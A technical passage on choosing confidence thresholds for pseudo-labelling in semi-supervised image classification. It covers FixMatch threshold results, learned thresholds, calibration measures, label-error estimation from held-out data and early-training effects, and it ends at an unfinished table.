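Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch on CIFAR-10 at eight thresholds, using the same 250 labelled images each time. The table shows coverage and label error at the end of training, and the error on the test set. The counts are calculated from these percentages using all 50,000 training images, because FixMatch's unlabelled data also includes the labelled images, without their labels.

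| τ | Coverage | Label error | Accepted labels | Wrong labels | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100.00% | 6.39% | 50,000 | 3,195 | 6.40% |
| 0.50 | 100.00% | 5.40% | 50,000 | 2,700 | 5.87% |
| 0.75 | 99.82% | 5.35% | 49,910 | 2,670 | 5.09% |
| 0.85 | 99.31% | 4.32% | 49,655 | 2,145 | 5.12% |
| 0.90 | 99.21% | 3.85% | 49,605 | 1,910 | 4.90% |
| 0.95 | 98.13% | 3.47% | 49,065 | 1,703 | 4.84% |
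| 0.97 | 96.35% | 2.30% | 48,175 | 1,108 | 5.00% |
| 0.99 | 92.14% | 2.06% | 46,070 | 949 | 5.05% |

Coverage is far higher than in the two-class model with means 2 apart. Even at τ = 0.99, the network accepts 92% of the images, because by the end of training it separates the ten classes well and is very confident about almost every image. It is also somewhat overconfident, since a calibrated model would have a label error below 1% at τ = 0.99.

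Each row describes a different model, so the table does not show the effect of changing the threshold on a trained model. The model trained at τ = 0.95 accepts 935 fewer labels than the one trained at τ = 0.25, but 1,492 fewer wrong ones. Filtering alone cannot remove more wrong labels than it removes in total, so the model trained at 0.95 must be more accurate, correctly labelling many images that the other gets wrong.

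At τ = 0.25 the network accepts every image, so its label error is its error rate on the training images, which is almost the same as its test error. The label error in the table therefore affects how well training goes and is also partly a result of it.

The most damaging wrong labels may have come much earlier, when the network was less accurate and a threshold of 0.95 rejected far more images. End-of-training figures cannot show this, but plotting coverage throughout training would show how many images each threshold rejected early on.

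Sohn and colleagues conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. The results at the lowest thresholds support this, but those at the highest do not. The networks trained at 0.25 and 0.50 used every image and had the highest test errors. The network trained at 0.99 had 754 fewer wrong labels than the one trained at 0.95, but it also had 2,241 fewer correct ones, and its test error was no lower.

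### How much of the difference is noise

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. For a model with a true error rate of about 5%, the standard error from testing on a sample of this size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

or about 0.2 percentage points. The gap between τ = 0.95 and τ = 0.99 is 0.21 points, which is 21 images.

Both models are tested on the same images, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Even so, a difference of 21 images would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 115 images that one model got right and the other got wrong. Two separately trained networks with error rates near 5% could easily differ on more than that. The gap between thresholds of 0.25 and 0.95 is 156 images, which is too large to be explained by chance in which images the test set contains.

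Results can also vary with the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the order of the images. Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch five times on the same 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, changing only the seed, and got test errors of 5.46%, 6.17%, 9.37%, 10.85% and 13.32%. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the errors from five runs with 40 labels ranged from 2.40% to 6.38%.

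Results vary less with 250 labels. Across five different sets of 250 CIFAR-10 labels, test error had a standard deviation of 0.33 points with the type of augmentation used in the threshold experiment. If that figure applies at every threshold, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.47 points. The 1.56-point gap between τ = 0.25 and τ = 0.95 is more than three times as large, so it is probably real. The 1.03-point gap between τ = 0.50 and τ = 0.95 is weaker evidence of a difference. From τ = 0.75 to τ = 0.99, all the test errors lie within 0.28 points of one another, which is too close to rank those thresholds from this experiment.

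Ranking the thresholds would take a lot of computing. With a standard deviation of 0.33 points, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.21 points would require about 39 runs at each threshold. With 40 labels, where the five runs above have a standard deviation of 3.3 points, the same chance of detecting even a one-point difference would require about 170 runs at each threshold.

Choosing a threshold on real data is harder still, because the held-out set is usually small. With 250 held-out images and an error rate of 5%, the standard error is 1.4 points, nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst thresholds in the FixMatch table. Training on those 250 labels instead would also double the labelled data. Tuning τ carefully is therefore rarely worthwhile when labels are scarce, although a held-out set can still reveal a threshold that makes training fail.

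The table also covers only one dataset, and Sohn and colleagues did not use 0.95 in every experiment. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, they set τ to 0.7 when 10% of the images had labels. With 1% labelled, they used 0.9 after tuning, along with distribution alignment, which adjusts the predicted class shares. They used 0.5 on CIFAR-10 when they replaced the usual strong augmentation with small changes designed to alter the model's predictions. They changed other settings in these experiments too, so the results do not show what the lower thresholds contributed.

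### Learning the threshold

Liu and colleagues make the strongest case that the exact threshold matters little. Their method, MTSSL, adjusts τ by gradient descent during training. They added it to FreeMatch and compared settings that made τ follow very different paths. The accuracy curves nearly overlapped with 40 or 250 labels on CIFAR-10, 250 on SVHN and 1,000 on STL-10, a set of larger photographs whose unlabelled images include some from other classes. The curves were similar but less close with 400 labels on CIFAR-100.

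They explain this by splitting the loss on accepted pseudo-labels into a part from correct labels, $L_C(\tau)$, and a part from wrong ones, $L_W(\tau)$. The target is $L^*$, the loss if the model trained on every correct pseudo-label and no wrong ones. The gap is

$$\big|\,(L^* - L_C(\tau)) - L_W(\tau)\,\big|$$

Raising τ increases the first term by removing correct labels and reduces the second by removing wrong ones, so two different thresholds can have the same gap.

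This explanation is weaker than the experiments because it shows that a tie is possible but gives no reason to expect one. The formula subtracts one kind of mistake from the other, so the loss from wrong labels can offset the loss from missing correct ones. If $L^*$ is 0.30, $L_C$ is 0.25 and $L_W$ is 0.05, the gap is zero, but the model is still training on wrong labels. Two thresholds with the same total loss can also produce different gradients.

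MTSSL also illustrates why a model cannot learn a good threshold simply by reducing its loss. An ordinary threshold is a hard cut-off with no useful gradient, so Liu and colleagues replace it with a smooth weight. For an example with confidence $c_i$ and cross-entropy $H_i$, the weight and the loss are

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(c_i-\tau)}}, \qquad L = \sum_i s_i H_i$$

They set *b* to 100, which makes the weight 0.993 at 0.05 above the threshold and 0.007 at 0.05 below it. The derivative with respect to τ is

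$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau} = -b\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)H_i$$

Every term in the sum is positive, so the derivative is always negative and gradient descent always raises τ. Raising the threshold reduces the loss by giving each example less weight, whether or not the labels are correct. In Liu and colleagues' experiment without a safeguard, τ rose above 1, higher than any confidence can be, and the model had almost no pseudo-labels to train on.

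They keep τ between 0 and 1 and add a penalty, $\lambda/\sqrt{1-\tau}$, that grows quickly as τ approaches 1. The threshold then tends to settle where the penalty balances the upward pressure. This prevents the collapse, but someone now has to choose λ instead of τ. The choice of λ does not seem critical either. As λ went from 0.003 to 0.1, accuracy stayed between 94.76% and 95.23% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, and between 93.78% and 94.44% on STL-10 with 1,000 labels.

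Some of their other results suggest that thresholds do matter. Starting τ at 0.3 instead of 0.6 produced more wrong pseudo-labels early in training, and the model's confusion between classes became worse later, even though τ could change. This comparison uses predictions within single batches, so it is only modest evidence, but it fits FixMatch's high test errors at thresholds of 0.25 and 0.50.

Replacing FixMatch's fixed threshold of 0.95 with MTSSL also improved accuracy when labels were very scarce. These are averages over five runs:

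| Dataset and labels | FixMatch, τ = 0.95 | FixMatch with MTSSL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 92.53% | 93.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 95.14% | 95.15% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 53.58% | 56.05% |
| CIFAR-100, 2,500 | 71.97% | 72.29% |
| SVHN, 40 | 96.19% | 98.02% |
| SVHN, 250 | 98.03% | 98.03% |
| STL-10, 40 | 64.03% | 66.47% |
| STL-10, 1,000 | 93.75% | 93.98% |

The gains are between 1.2 and 2.5 points with the fewest labels and at most 0.3 points otherwise. They suggest that the threshold can matter, but MTSSL also replaces the hard cut-off with smooth weights, which may account for part of the improvement. The gain on STL-10 with 40 labels is uncertain because the FixMatch runs in that setting have a standard deviation of 4.14 points.

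Results for the same method can differ between research groups by more than any of these gains. Liu and colleagues list 92.53% accuracy for FixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, while Sohn and colleagues reported 88.61% with the same threshold and type of network. Comparisons between thresholds are therefore much more reliable when every run uses the same code, labelled images and evaluation method.

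### When the choice matters

The two sets of findings are mostly compatible. In the FixMatch experiment, all thresholds from 0.75 to 0.99 gave about the same test error, much as Liu and colleagues would expect. The clearest harm came from thresholds of 0.5 or lower, and Liu and colleagues' experiment with a starting value of 0.3 also suggests harm. So on these benchmarks, the exact threshold matters little within a fairly wide range.

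The range is wide partly because many thresholds accept nearly the same images once the network is confident. By the end of FixMatch training, coverage at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.95 differs by only 845 images out of 50,000. The two-class model behaves similarly when the classes are far apart. Early in training, the confidences are more spread out, so the same two thresholds can select very different sets. This early stage may determine whether the network becomes accurate enough for the threshold to stop mattering.

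The number of training rounds may matter as well. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, studied repeated self-training on two Gaussian classes, with new unlabelled data in each round. Discarding uncertain examples greatly reduced the error when there were few rounds, especially if the first classifier was poor, but made little difference when there were many. The best strategy with many rounds was to use soft labels and change the classifier only slightly each time, so that no single set of labels had much influence.

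Takahashi's calculations rely on a method from statistical physics that lacks a full mathematical proof, but they agree well with simulations. It is less clear how they apply to FixMatch, which uses hard labels and updates them at every training step. Still, they suggest that a threshold matters most when a weak classifier has few chances to correct its early mistakes.

A threshold of 0.95 can be much stricter on other data than on CIFAR-10. *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026) used it to classify photographs of the sky. Coverage averaged 34.5% over five runs with 100 labelled images, and 43.9% with 299. With coverage this low, a lower threshold could add thousands of pseudo-labels, but whether they would help depends on how many are wrong.

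*CoVar* (2026) concludes, contrary to Liu and colleagues, that methods with a fixed threshold are highly sensitive to its value. Its plots for PASCAL VOC, a dataset where the model labels every pixel of an image, show that a higher τ makes the accepted pseudo-labels more accurate but sharply reduces their number. The threshold therefore changes the training labels a great deal, but the final model's accuracy may change less, since cleaner labels and lower coverage can offset each other, as in Oymak and Gulcu's example.

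Measuring coverage at several thresholds, both early and late in training, is a simple check that needs no extra labels. If 0.75 and 0.95 accept nearly the same examples throughout, the choice between them is unlikely to matter much. If their coverage differs widely, it is worth training at both values with several seeds.

This check can still miss a problem if the few extra examples are mostly wrong. Tarubinga found that 98% of the pixels in PASCAL VOC validation images had a confidence of at least 0.95 when the model started from DINOv2, compared with 53% for an older type of network. Even with so few pixels left to add, the looser adaptive rule described in the previous section scored about five points lower than the strict threshold of 0.95. The DINOv2 model was usually right about the pixels above 0.95, but much less accurate than its confidence implied on the few below it.

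## Checking whether confidence matches accuracy

If a model is calibrated, at most 5% of the pseudo-labels accepted at τ = 0.95 are wrong. But training on hard pseudo-labels tends to make a model overconfident, and the same threshold can then let in several times as many errors. Measuring the actual error rate requires comparing the accepted pseudo-labels with true labels that the model has not trained on.

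### The same threshold on an overconfident model

The two-class model from the previous section shows the effect exactly. Doubling the slope of the calibrated classifier changes its probability for class B from $1/(1+e^{-2x})$ to $1/(1+e^{-4x})$. Its predictions stay the same, but an example now reaches τ = 0.95 at a distance of only

$$t = \tfrac{1}{4}\log\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 0.74$$

from the boundary, half the distance that the calibrated classifier requires.

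| At τ = 0.95 | Calibrated | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 32.5% | 64.5% |
| Label error | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| Average confidence of accepted labels | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Chance that a label exactly at the threshold is wrong | 5.0% | 18.7% |

The overconfident classifier accepts twice as many examples, with three times the label error. Its average confidence of 99.1% wrongly implies a label error of only 0.9%.

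A threshold of 0.95 on the overconfident model accepts the same examples as a threshold of 0.81 on a calibrated classifier. It is therefore much looser than it looks, and would have to be 0.997 to get the 2.1% label error in the table. Coverage does not reveal the problem, because a calibrated classifier could also accept 64.5% of the examples if the classes were further apart.

### Measuring calibration

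The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1, and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin *m*, *M* is the number of bins and *N* is the number of predictions. If the model is overconfident in every bin, the ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The overconfident classifier above has an average confidence of 91.7% and an accuracy of 84.1%, so its ECE is about 7.5 percentage points.

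In *CalibrateMix*, Rahman, Mohan and colleagues (2025) measured the ECE of FixMatch on several benchmarks, averaging three runs. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's average confidence if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin and is otherwise an upper limit on it.

| Dataset | Labels per class | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
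| SVHN | 4 | 96.4% | 1.0 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92.7% | 5.4 | 98.1% |
| STL-10 | 4 | 63.7% | 32.7 | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 55.6% | 35.9 | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 70.1% | 21.2 | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 77.1% | 15.7 | 92.9% |

Accuracy ranges from 56% to 96%, but the sum stays between 91% and 98%. FixMatch's confidence ends up very high almost regardless of its accuracy, so it is least reliable on the hard datasets, where there are the most errors for a threshold to remove. On CIFAR-100, Rahman and colleagues found that fewer than 65% of predictions with confidence above 0.9 were correct. More than 13% of the pseudo-labels in use were still wrong late in training.

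ECE is an imperfect measure of confirmation bias, though some researchers use it as one. *CATCHFed* (2025), which trains a shared model across many devices, compares three methods this way, with ECEs of 27.12, 15.51 and 5.86. But a network can be overconfident without pseudo-labels. For example, Rahman and colleagues' fully supervised CIFAR-100 network has an ECE of 6.8. ECE also averages over all predictions, whereas label error depends only on those above the threshold.

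### Why hard pseudo-labels make a model overconfident

If FixMatch's predictions for the weak and strong views of an image have the same top class, the loss for that image is

$$-\log \max_k p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class *k* on the strongly augmented view. This quantity is called the min-entropy. It reaches zero only when one class has a probability of 1, so training keeps raising the leading class. Mishra, Murugesan and colleagues (2024), in *Do not trust what you trust*, found that the two views agreed for more than 80% of the accepted images once training was under way. The result was similar for FixMatch, FreeMatch and FlexMatch, a method with class-specific thresholds.

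Mishra and colleagues compare this with the ordinary Shannon entropy, which some older methods minimise. With two classes, let *p* be the larger probability and *z* the gap between the two logits. The gradients with respect to *z* are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z}\big(-\log p\big) = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{\partial H_{\text{Shannon}}}{\partial z} = -p(1-p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At *p* = 0.5, the Shannon gradient is zero, so an undecided prediction stays undecided until training on other examples changes it. The min-entropy gradient is largest near this point, where it approaches −0.5. At *p* = 0.6, the Shannon gradient is −0.10 and the min-entropy gradient is −0.40. Above about *p* = 0.78, the Shannon gradient is the larger of the two, so min-entropy has the stronger effect mainly on uncertain predictions, which are common early in training.

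A threshold weakens this argument somewhat. FixMatch ignores an image if the prediction on its weak view is uncertain, so min-entropy acts only on images that the model already labels confidently. The prediction on the strong view of such an image can still be uncertain, though, and training then pushes that prediction towards certainty.

The logits that Mishra and colleagues recorded fit this explanation. For STL-10 images from one class, the largest logit among the other nine classes was about 7.5 in a network trained only on labelled images. With pseudo-labels it was nearly 12.5, so the model had become more confident in its mistakes. On CIFAR-100, adding pseudo-labels made the network more accurate but worse calibrated.

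*Are We Overconfident in Models and Results* (2026), a study of three-dimensional medical scans, describes the same process and notes that confidence alone cannot detect it. Once training has raised the confidence of a wrong prediction to 0.99, confidence no longer distinguishes it from a correct one.

### Attempts to improve calibration

Rizve, Duarte and colleagues (2021) argued in *In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* that the method performs poorly because poorly calibrated models make confident mistakes.

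Mishra and colleagues tried to limit the logits directly. For images whose two views agree, they add a penalty whenever the leading logit exceeds another by more than a margin *m*:

$$\lambda\sum_k \max\big(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\big)$$

They tested it with three methods on three datasets, each at two label counts, using pretrained vision transformers. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all 18 settings, and the error rate fell in 16. The table shows five of these settings, including the two where the error rate rose. EuroSAT is a set of satellite images.

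| Method, dataset and labels | Error, without and with penalty | ECE, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FixMatch, CIFAR-100, 200 | 31.28% → 27.57% | 27.77 → 21.56 |
| FixMatch, EuroSAT, 20 | 11.88% → 7.19% | 8.36 → 4.66 |
| FixMatch, STL-10, 40 | 16.13% → 17.55% | 10.27 → 7.83 |
| FlexMatch, CIFAR-100, 400 | 17.61% → 18.15% | 11.95 → 11.61 |
| FreeMatch, STL-10, 40 | 14.88% → 13.18% | 10.49 → 3.74 |

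These are averages of three runs, and some vary a lot. For instance, the EuroSAT errors have standard deviations of about 5 to 6 points. Calibration improves much more consistently than accuracy does.

*On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-supervised Learning* (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) replaces the network's last layer with a Bayesian one, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. The model draws several sets of weights, averages their predictions, and accepts a pseudo-label if the predictions vary little between draws. This adds only about 2–5% to training time.

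They applied it to FixMatch and to UDA, a similar method with soft pseudo-labels. On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FixMatch's accuracy rose from 56.4% to 59.0% and its ECE fell from 36.6 to 33.1. UDA's accuracy rose much more, from 44.0% to 59.7%, and its ECE fell from 49.1 to 31.0. With 10,000 labels, FixMatch's accuracy did not change. *Mitigating Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Learning via Efficient Bayesian Model Averaging* (2023), the published version, also reports a gain of up to 16% on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels.

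Loh and colleagues argue from a strong correlation in their experiments that better calibration improves accuracy, but part of that correlation comes from how ECE is calculated. When average confidence barely changes, a gain in accuracy lowers ECE by about the same amount. Across their CIFAR-100 results for FixMatch and UDA, with and without the Bayesian layer, accuracy plus ECE stays between 90.7% and 93.1%. Adding the layer to UDA lowers ECE by 18.1 points, 15.7 of which come from higher accuracy. The Bayesian version of UDA also used softer labels and a different acceptance rule, either of which could explain part of the gain in accuracy.

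In other experiments, better calibration did not come with higher accuracy. Rahman and colleagues' method blends easy labelled images with hard unlabelled ones, and hard labelled images with easy unlabelled ones. On ImageNet, it lowered FixMatch's expected calibration error (ECE) from 9.44 to 8.45, but the error rate stayed almost the same, at 43.54% without it and 43.61% with it. On CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels, ordinary random mixup had a higher ECE than their method (14.78 against 12.68) but a lower error rate (27.17% against 28.34%).

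### Why ranking matters more than calibration

A threshold separates higher-confidence examples from lower-confidence ones, so its success depends mainly on whether correct predictions rank above wrong ones. The calibrated and overconfident classifiers in the two-class model rank every example in the same order, so they offer the same combinations of coverage and label error, but at different values of τ.

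Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a trained network, divides all the logits by a constant. This makes a confidence threshold easier to interpret. With two classes, it doesn't change how examples rank by confidence, so a threshold cannot separate right labels from wrong ones any better. With more classes, the ranking can change a little.

A score can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for selection. Suppose the two-class classifier gave every prediction a confidence of 0.841, its overall accuracy. These scores would be calibrated, since 84.1% of the predictions are correct, but any threshold would accept either all the predictions or none.

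The invented table of ten animal pictures shows what a better ranking would achieve. The model labelled a fox as a dog with a confidence of 0.97, higher than its confidence in four of the correct predictions. The strictest useful threshold, 0.98, accepts three images with no errors, but any threshold low enough to accept more images also accepts the fox. If another score put the fox below 0.84 and left the other scores unchanged, a threshold of 0.84 would double coverage to six images, all correctly labelled.

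One way to measure ranking is to pair every correct prediction with every wrong one and count how often the correct one has the higher confidence. In the invented table, this is true for 15 of the 21 pairs, or 71%. Random scores would give about 50%, and a perfect ranking would give 100%. Like ECE, this measure needs true labels.

### Choosing a label error instead of a threshold

Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Confidence Scores and Thresholds in Pseudolabeling-based SSL*, start from the label error that the user is willing to accept, ε. They look for the score *g* and threshold *t* that accept the most examples within this limit:

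$$\max_{g,\,t}\ \text{coverage}(g,t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label error}(g,t) \le \varepsilon$$

The classifier still supplies the pseudo-labels, but a separate score decides which ones to use. The method needs two sets of labelled examples that the classifier does not train on. It repeats the following steps at intervals, because the classifier keeps changing:

1. A small two-layer network learns the score from the first held-out set. Its inputs are the outputs of the classifier's last two layers, which contain more information than the final probabilities. The true labels show which of the classifier's predictions are right.
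2. The method tries a range of thresholds on the second held-out set. It chooses the lowest one whose observed label error, plus a safety margin, is at most ε. If none qualifies, it accepts no examples.
3. The classifier labels the unlabelled data, and the examples whose scores reach the threshold join the training.

As in MTSSL, a smooth curve replaces the hard cut-off in the first step. Vishwakarma and colleagues minimise

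$$-\widetilde{\text{coverage}}(g,t) + \lambda\,\widetilde{\text{label error}}(g,t)$$

where the tildes mark the smooth versions. In MTSSL, gradient descent always raised the threshold because rejecting any example reduced the loss. Here, rejecting a correct label increases the loss by lowering coverage. Only true labels make this possible, because the method has to know which predictions are correct.

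The threshold from the first step may fit its held-out set too closely, which is why the second step chooses it again on new data. If $\hat{E}$ is the observed label error, the condition is

$$\hat{E} + 0.25\sqrt{\hat{E}(1-\hat{E})} \le \varepsilon$$

For ε = 5%, this allows an observed error of only about 1.7%. For ε = 1%, it allows about 0.12%, or one mistake in 1,000 accepted examples.

### Results and costs

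Vishwakarma and colleagues added the method to FixMatch and FreeMatch with ε = 5%. The table shows average accuracy over three runs:

| | CIFAR-10, 250 labels | CIFAR-100, 2,500 labels | SVHN, 250 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 90.80% | 59.09% | 97.57% |
| FixMatch with learned score | 92.69% | 69.10% | 96.54% |
| FreeMatch | 92.26% | 63.13% | 92.90% |
| FreeMatch with learned score | 93.10% | 68.76% | 96.65% |

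The ten-point gain for FixMatch on CIFAR-100 is far larger than the variation between runs, which has a standard deviation of about one point. But on SVHN the method made FixMatch worse, raising the error rate from 2.43% to 3.46%. With standard deviations of about 0.1 points, this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. FixMatch was already very accurate and well calibrated on SVHN in Rahman and colleagues' tests, so a new score had little to improve.

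The same experiments tested the two earlier attempts at calibration. On CIFAR-100, FixMatch reached 54.16% with Mishra and colleagues' penalty and 56.60% with the Bayesian layer, both below the 59.09% of plain FixMatch. This supports the view that a better ranking would improve selection more than better calibration would, though both methods had worked under other settings in the papers that proposed them.

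The FixMatch baseline on CIFAR-100 is weak. Vishwakarma and colleagues trained it for 70,000 steps, but researchers usually train it for about a million. They trained their own method for 25,000 steps, which takes about the same time because each step is almost three times as slow. Rahman and colleagues trained FixMatch for about a million steps with a larger network and the same number of labels, and reached 70.1% accuracy, slightly above the 69.10% for the learned score. The experiment shows that the method helps when training is short, but not that it beats FixMatch after full training.

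The method also uses many labels that the classifier never trains on:

| Dataset | Labels for training | Held-out labels for the score and threshold |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 2,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 6,000 |
| SVHN | 250 | 6,000 |

On CIFAR-10 there are eight held-out labels for each training label, but someone who had 2,250 labels could train on nearly all of them. In Loh and colleagues' experiments, going from 250 to 2,500 CIFAR-10 labels increased FixMatch's accuracy from 94.2% to 95.7%. This 1.5-point gain is close to the 1.9 points from the learned score. On CIFAR-100, Rahman and colleagues' FixMatch gained 7 points when the labels increased from 2,500 to 10,000. These comparisons are rough because the training settings differ, but they suggest that extra training labels could bring much of the same benefit.

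Every baseline in Vishwakarma and colleagues' experiments also used a large labelled validation set to pick the best version of the model, so the comparison is fair for someone who already has such a set and will not train on it. In their conference talk, they acknowledge that the need for validation data can be a bottleneck in practice.

Smaller held-out sets can reduce accuracy. With 500 held-out CIFAR-10 labels in total, FixMatch with the learned score fell to 82.67%, about eight points below plain FixMatch, and its results varied widely between runs. With 1,000, it reached 91.74%. So in this setting, the method needs roughly four times as many held-out labels as training labels to be worth using.

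### How much label error training can tolerate

Because the method controls label error more directly than a fixed τ, Vishwakarma and colleagues could test how much of it training tolerates. They kept ε constant throughout each run, and trained three runs at each value:

| ε | FixMatch, CIFAR-10 | FreeMatch, CIFAR-10 | FixMatch, CIFAR-100 | FreeMatch, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93.05% | 92.11% | 69.19% | 70.13% |
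| 0.05 | 92.69% | 93.10% | 69.10% | 68.76% |
| 0.10 | 91.54% | 92.31% | 65.01% | 64.95% |
| 0.20 | 88.35% | 83.89% | 53.88% | 59.83% |
| 0.40 | 56.72% | 52.17% | 23.58% | 24.09% |

Accuracy does not clearly differ between ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.05. On CIFAR-100, it drops by about four points when ε rises from 0.05 to 0.10, while on CIFAR-10 it falls little until ε reaches 0.20. At ε = 0.40 the standard deviations are between 17 and 25 points, so some runs did far worse than others.

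This looks more alarming than Sohn and colleagues' experiment, where FixMatch accepted every image at τ = 0.25 and still had only 6.4% error. One likely reason is that FixMatch trained for far more steps, so it had more time to correct its early labels. The runs with the learned score also keep old pseudo-labels for images that no longer pass the threshold, which could prolong early mistakes. A label error of 20% may therefore do less damage in ordinary FixMatch than the table suggests. Vishwakarma and colleagues also changed ε during training, which the next section covers.

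### What a small labelled set can show

Anyone with held-out labels can estimate label error without learning a new score, by applying the model and its threshold to the held-out examples and counting how many accepted pseudo-labels are wrong. However, a small count is only weak evidence about the true error rate.

Suppose *n* held-out examples pass the threshold and all their pseudo-labels are correct. If the true label error were *u*, this would happen with probability $(1-u)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the label error is below 5%, *n* must be large enough that

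$$0.95^{\,n} \le 0.05$$

The smallest such *n* is 59. If some of the labels turn out to be wrong, the number required is higher:

| Wrong labels found | To show label error below 10% | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers count only accepted examples. In the sky-photograph experiment described earlier, coverage averaged 34.5% with 100 labels, so getting 59 accepted examples would take about 171 held-out labels, more than the experiment used for training.

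A good threshold can easily fail this test. If the true label error is 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 59 labels is only 55%. If it is 3%, the chance is 17%, and showing reliably that the error is below 5% would take more than 600 accepted examples. With only 40 or 250 labels in total, it is usually better to train on nearly all of them than to reserve many for this test or for tuning τ.

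The calculation also assumes that the threshold was chosen without looking at the held-out labels. Trying twenty thresholds and keeping the lowest one that passes makes it much more likely that the chosen threshold passed by chance. A simple solution is to fix the list of thresholds in advance, test them from the strictest down, and stop at the first failure. The strictest threshold must still accept enough held-out examples to have a chance of passing.

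Vishwakarma and colleagues' rule lacks this protection, and its safety margin disappears when the observed error is zero. With separate thresholds for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, their 3,000 labels would leave about 30 per class. If all 30 pseudo-labels in a class were correct, the threshold would pass even at ε = 1%, although 30 correct labels show only that the label error is below about 9.5%. The rule is much safer with a single threshold and 1,000 accepted examples. With 17 mistakes among those examples, the threshold would pass at ε = 5%, and the label error would be shown to be below about 2.6%.

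Checking pseudo-labels by hand during training can require less labelling. Someone labels a random sample of the accepted examples without seeing the model's answers. Because no rejected examples are labelled, 59 new labels are enough for the basic test whatever the coverage. The sample also comes from the data the model is training on, where the model may be more confident than on new examples. The checked examples can later join the labelled training set, but further checks then need a new sample.

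These estimates apply only to the version of the model being tested, so a label error of 2% at one point in training does not guarantee 2% later. The held-out examples must also resemble the unlabelled data. If they come from one hospital and the unlabelled scans from another, the label error measured on the held-out examples may be much lower than the error on the unlabelled scans.

### What to log during training

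Several useful measurements need no labels:

- Coverage at a range of thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, because it shows how many examples a change of threshold would add or remove.
- The average confidence on all unlabelled examples, including those the threshold rejects.
- The number of accepted pseudo-labels in each class. A class that disappears or grows very quickly is an early sign of trouble.
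- The share of accepted images whose weak and strong views have the same top class. When this is high, most of the unlabelled loss only makes existing predictions more confident.
- The share of pseudo-labels that have changed since the last check. If it falls almost to zero while the model is still inaccurate, the model has probably settled on its mistakes.

With held-out labels or a sample checked by hand, it is worth adding:

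- Accuracy and average confidence on the same examples. The gap between them is easier to estimate from a small set than ECE, which divides the examples into bins.
- The number of accepted examples and the number with wrong pseudo-labels, with the upper limit on label error. The counts matter because 0 mistakes in 10 and 0 in 300 are very different results.
- How often a correct prediction has a higher confidence than a wrong one. If this is close to 50%, changing the threshold will not help much.

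Rising coverage can mean that the model is improving or that it is becoming overconfident, and only checking its predictions against the labelled examples can show which. When Loh and colleagues tracked FixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, confidence kept rising while a growing share of the accepted pseudo-labels were wrong, and test accuracy eventually fell. *Debiasing, calibrating, and improving Semi-supervised Learning performance via simple Ensemble Projector* (2023) also found that average confidence was usually higher than accuracy for two other methods on ImageNet.

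If confidence rises while held-out accuracy stays flat or falls, the safest response is to return to an earlier saved version of the model and raise the threshold. Raising the threshold alone may achieve little, because the wrong labels may already have confidences close to 1.

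## Handling noisy labels early in training

In pseudo-labelling, a network learns from its own predictions, which are least accurate at the start of training. A high confidence threshold keeps out most of the mistakes, but few early predictions reach it, so the unlabelled data contribute almost nothing. A low threshold puts the data to use sooner but lets in many more wrong labels. Some methods delay the pseudo-labels or change the threshold during training, while others train a new network once better labels are available.

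### How much the first labels matter

*FlexMatch* (2021) describes networks that put most of the unlabelled images into a single class early in training, depending on their initial weights.

Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, studied the effect on a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, one per class. They trained FlexMatch for 200 iterations. The pseudo-labels ended up about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 labels per class, but much less accurate with two. After the first 25 iterations, training corrected few of the remaining mistakes.

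In one experiment, researchers gave a network better labels for five epochs at a time, which they made by grouping the points into clusters and spreading each known label through its cluster. On average over 20 runs, adding the cluster labels at the very start raised the final accuracy more than adding them a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through. However, the network's own labels improve during training while the cluster labels stay the same, so the cluster labels were a larger improvement on the network's own labels early on. The experiment therefore shows that better labels help more early in training, but it doesn't show that a given wrong label does more harm then.

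On CIFAR-10 with only ten labelled images, Wen and colleagues made the extra labels by clustering the features of a network pretrained without labels. They compared randomly chosen labelled images with images chosen from near the cluster centres:

| Labelled images | Without extra labels | With extra labels early in training |
|---|---|---|
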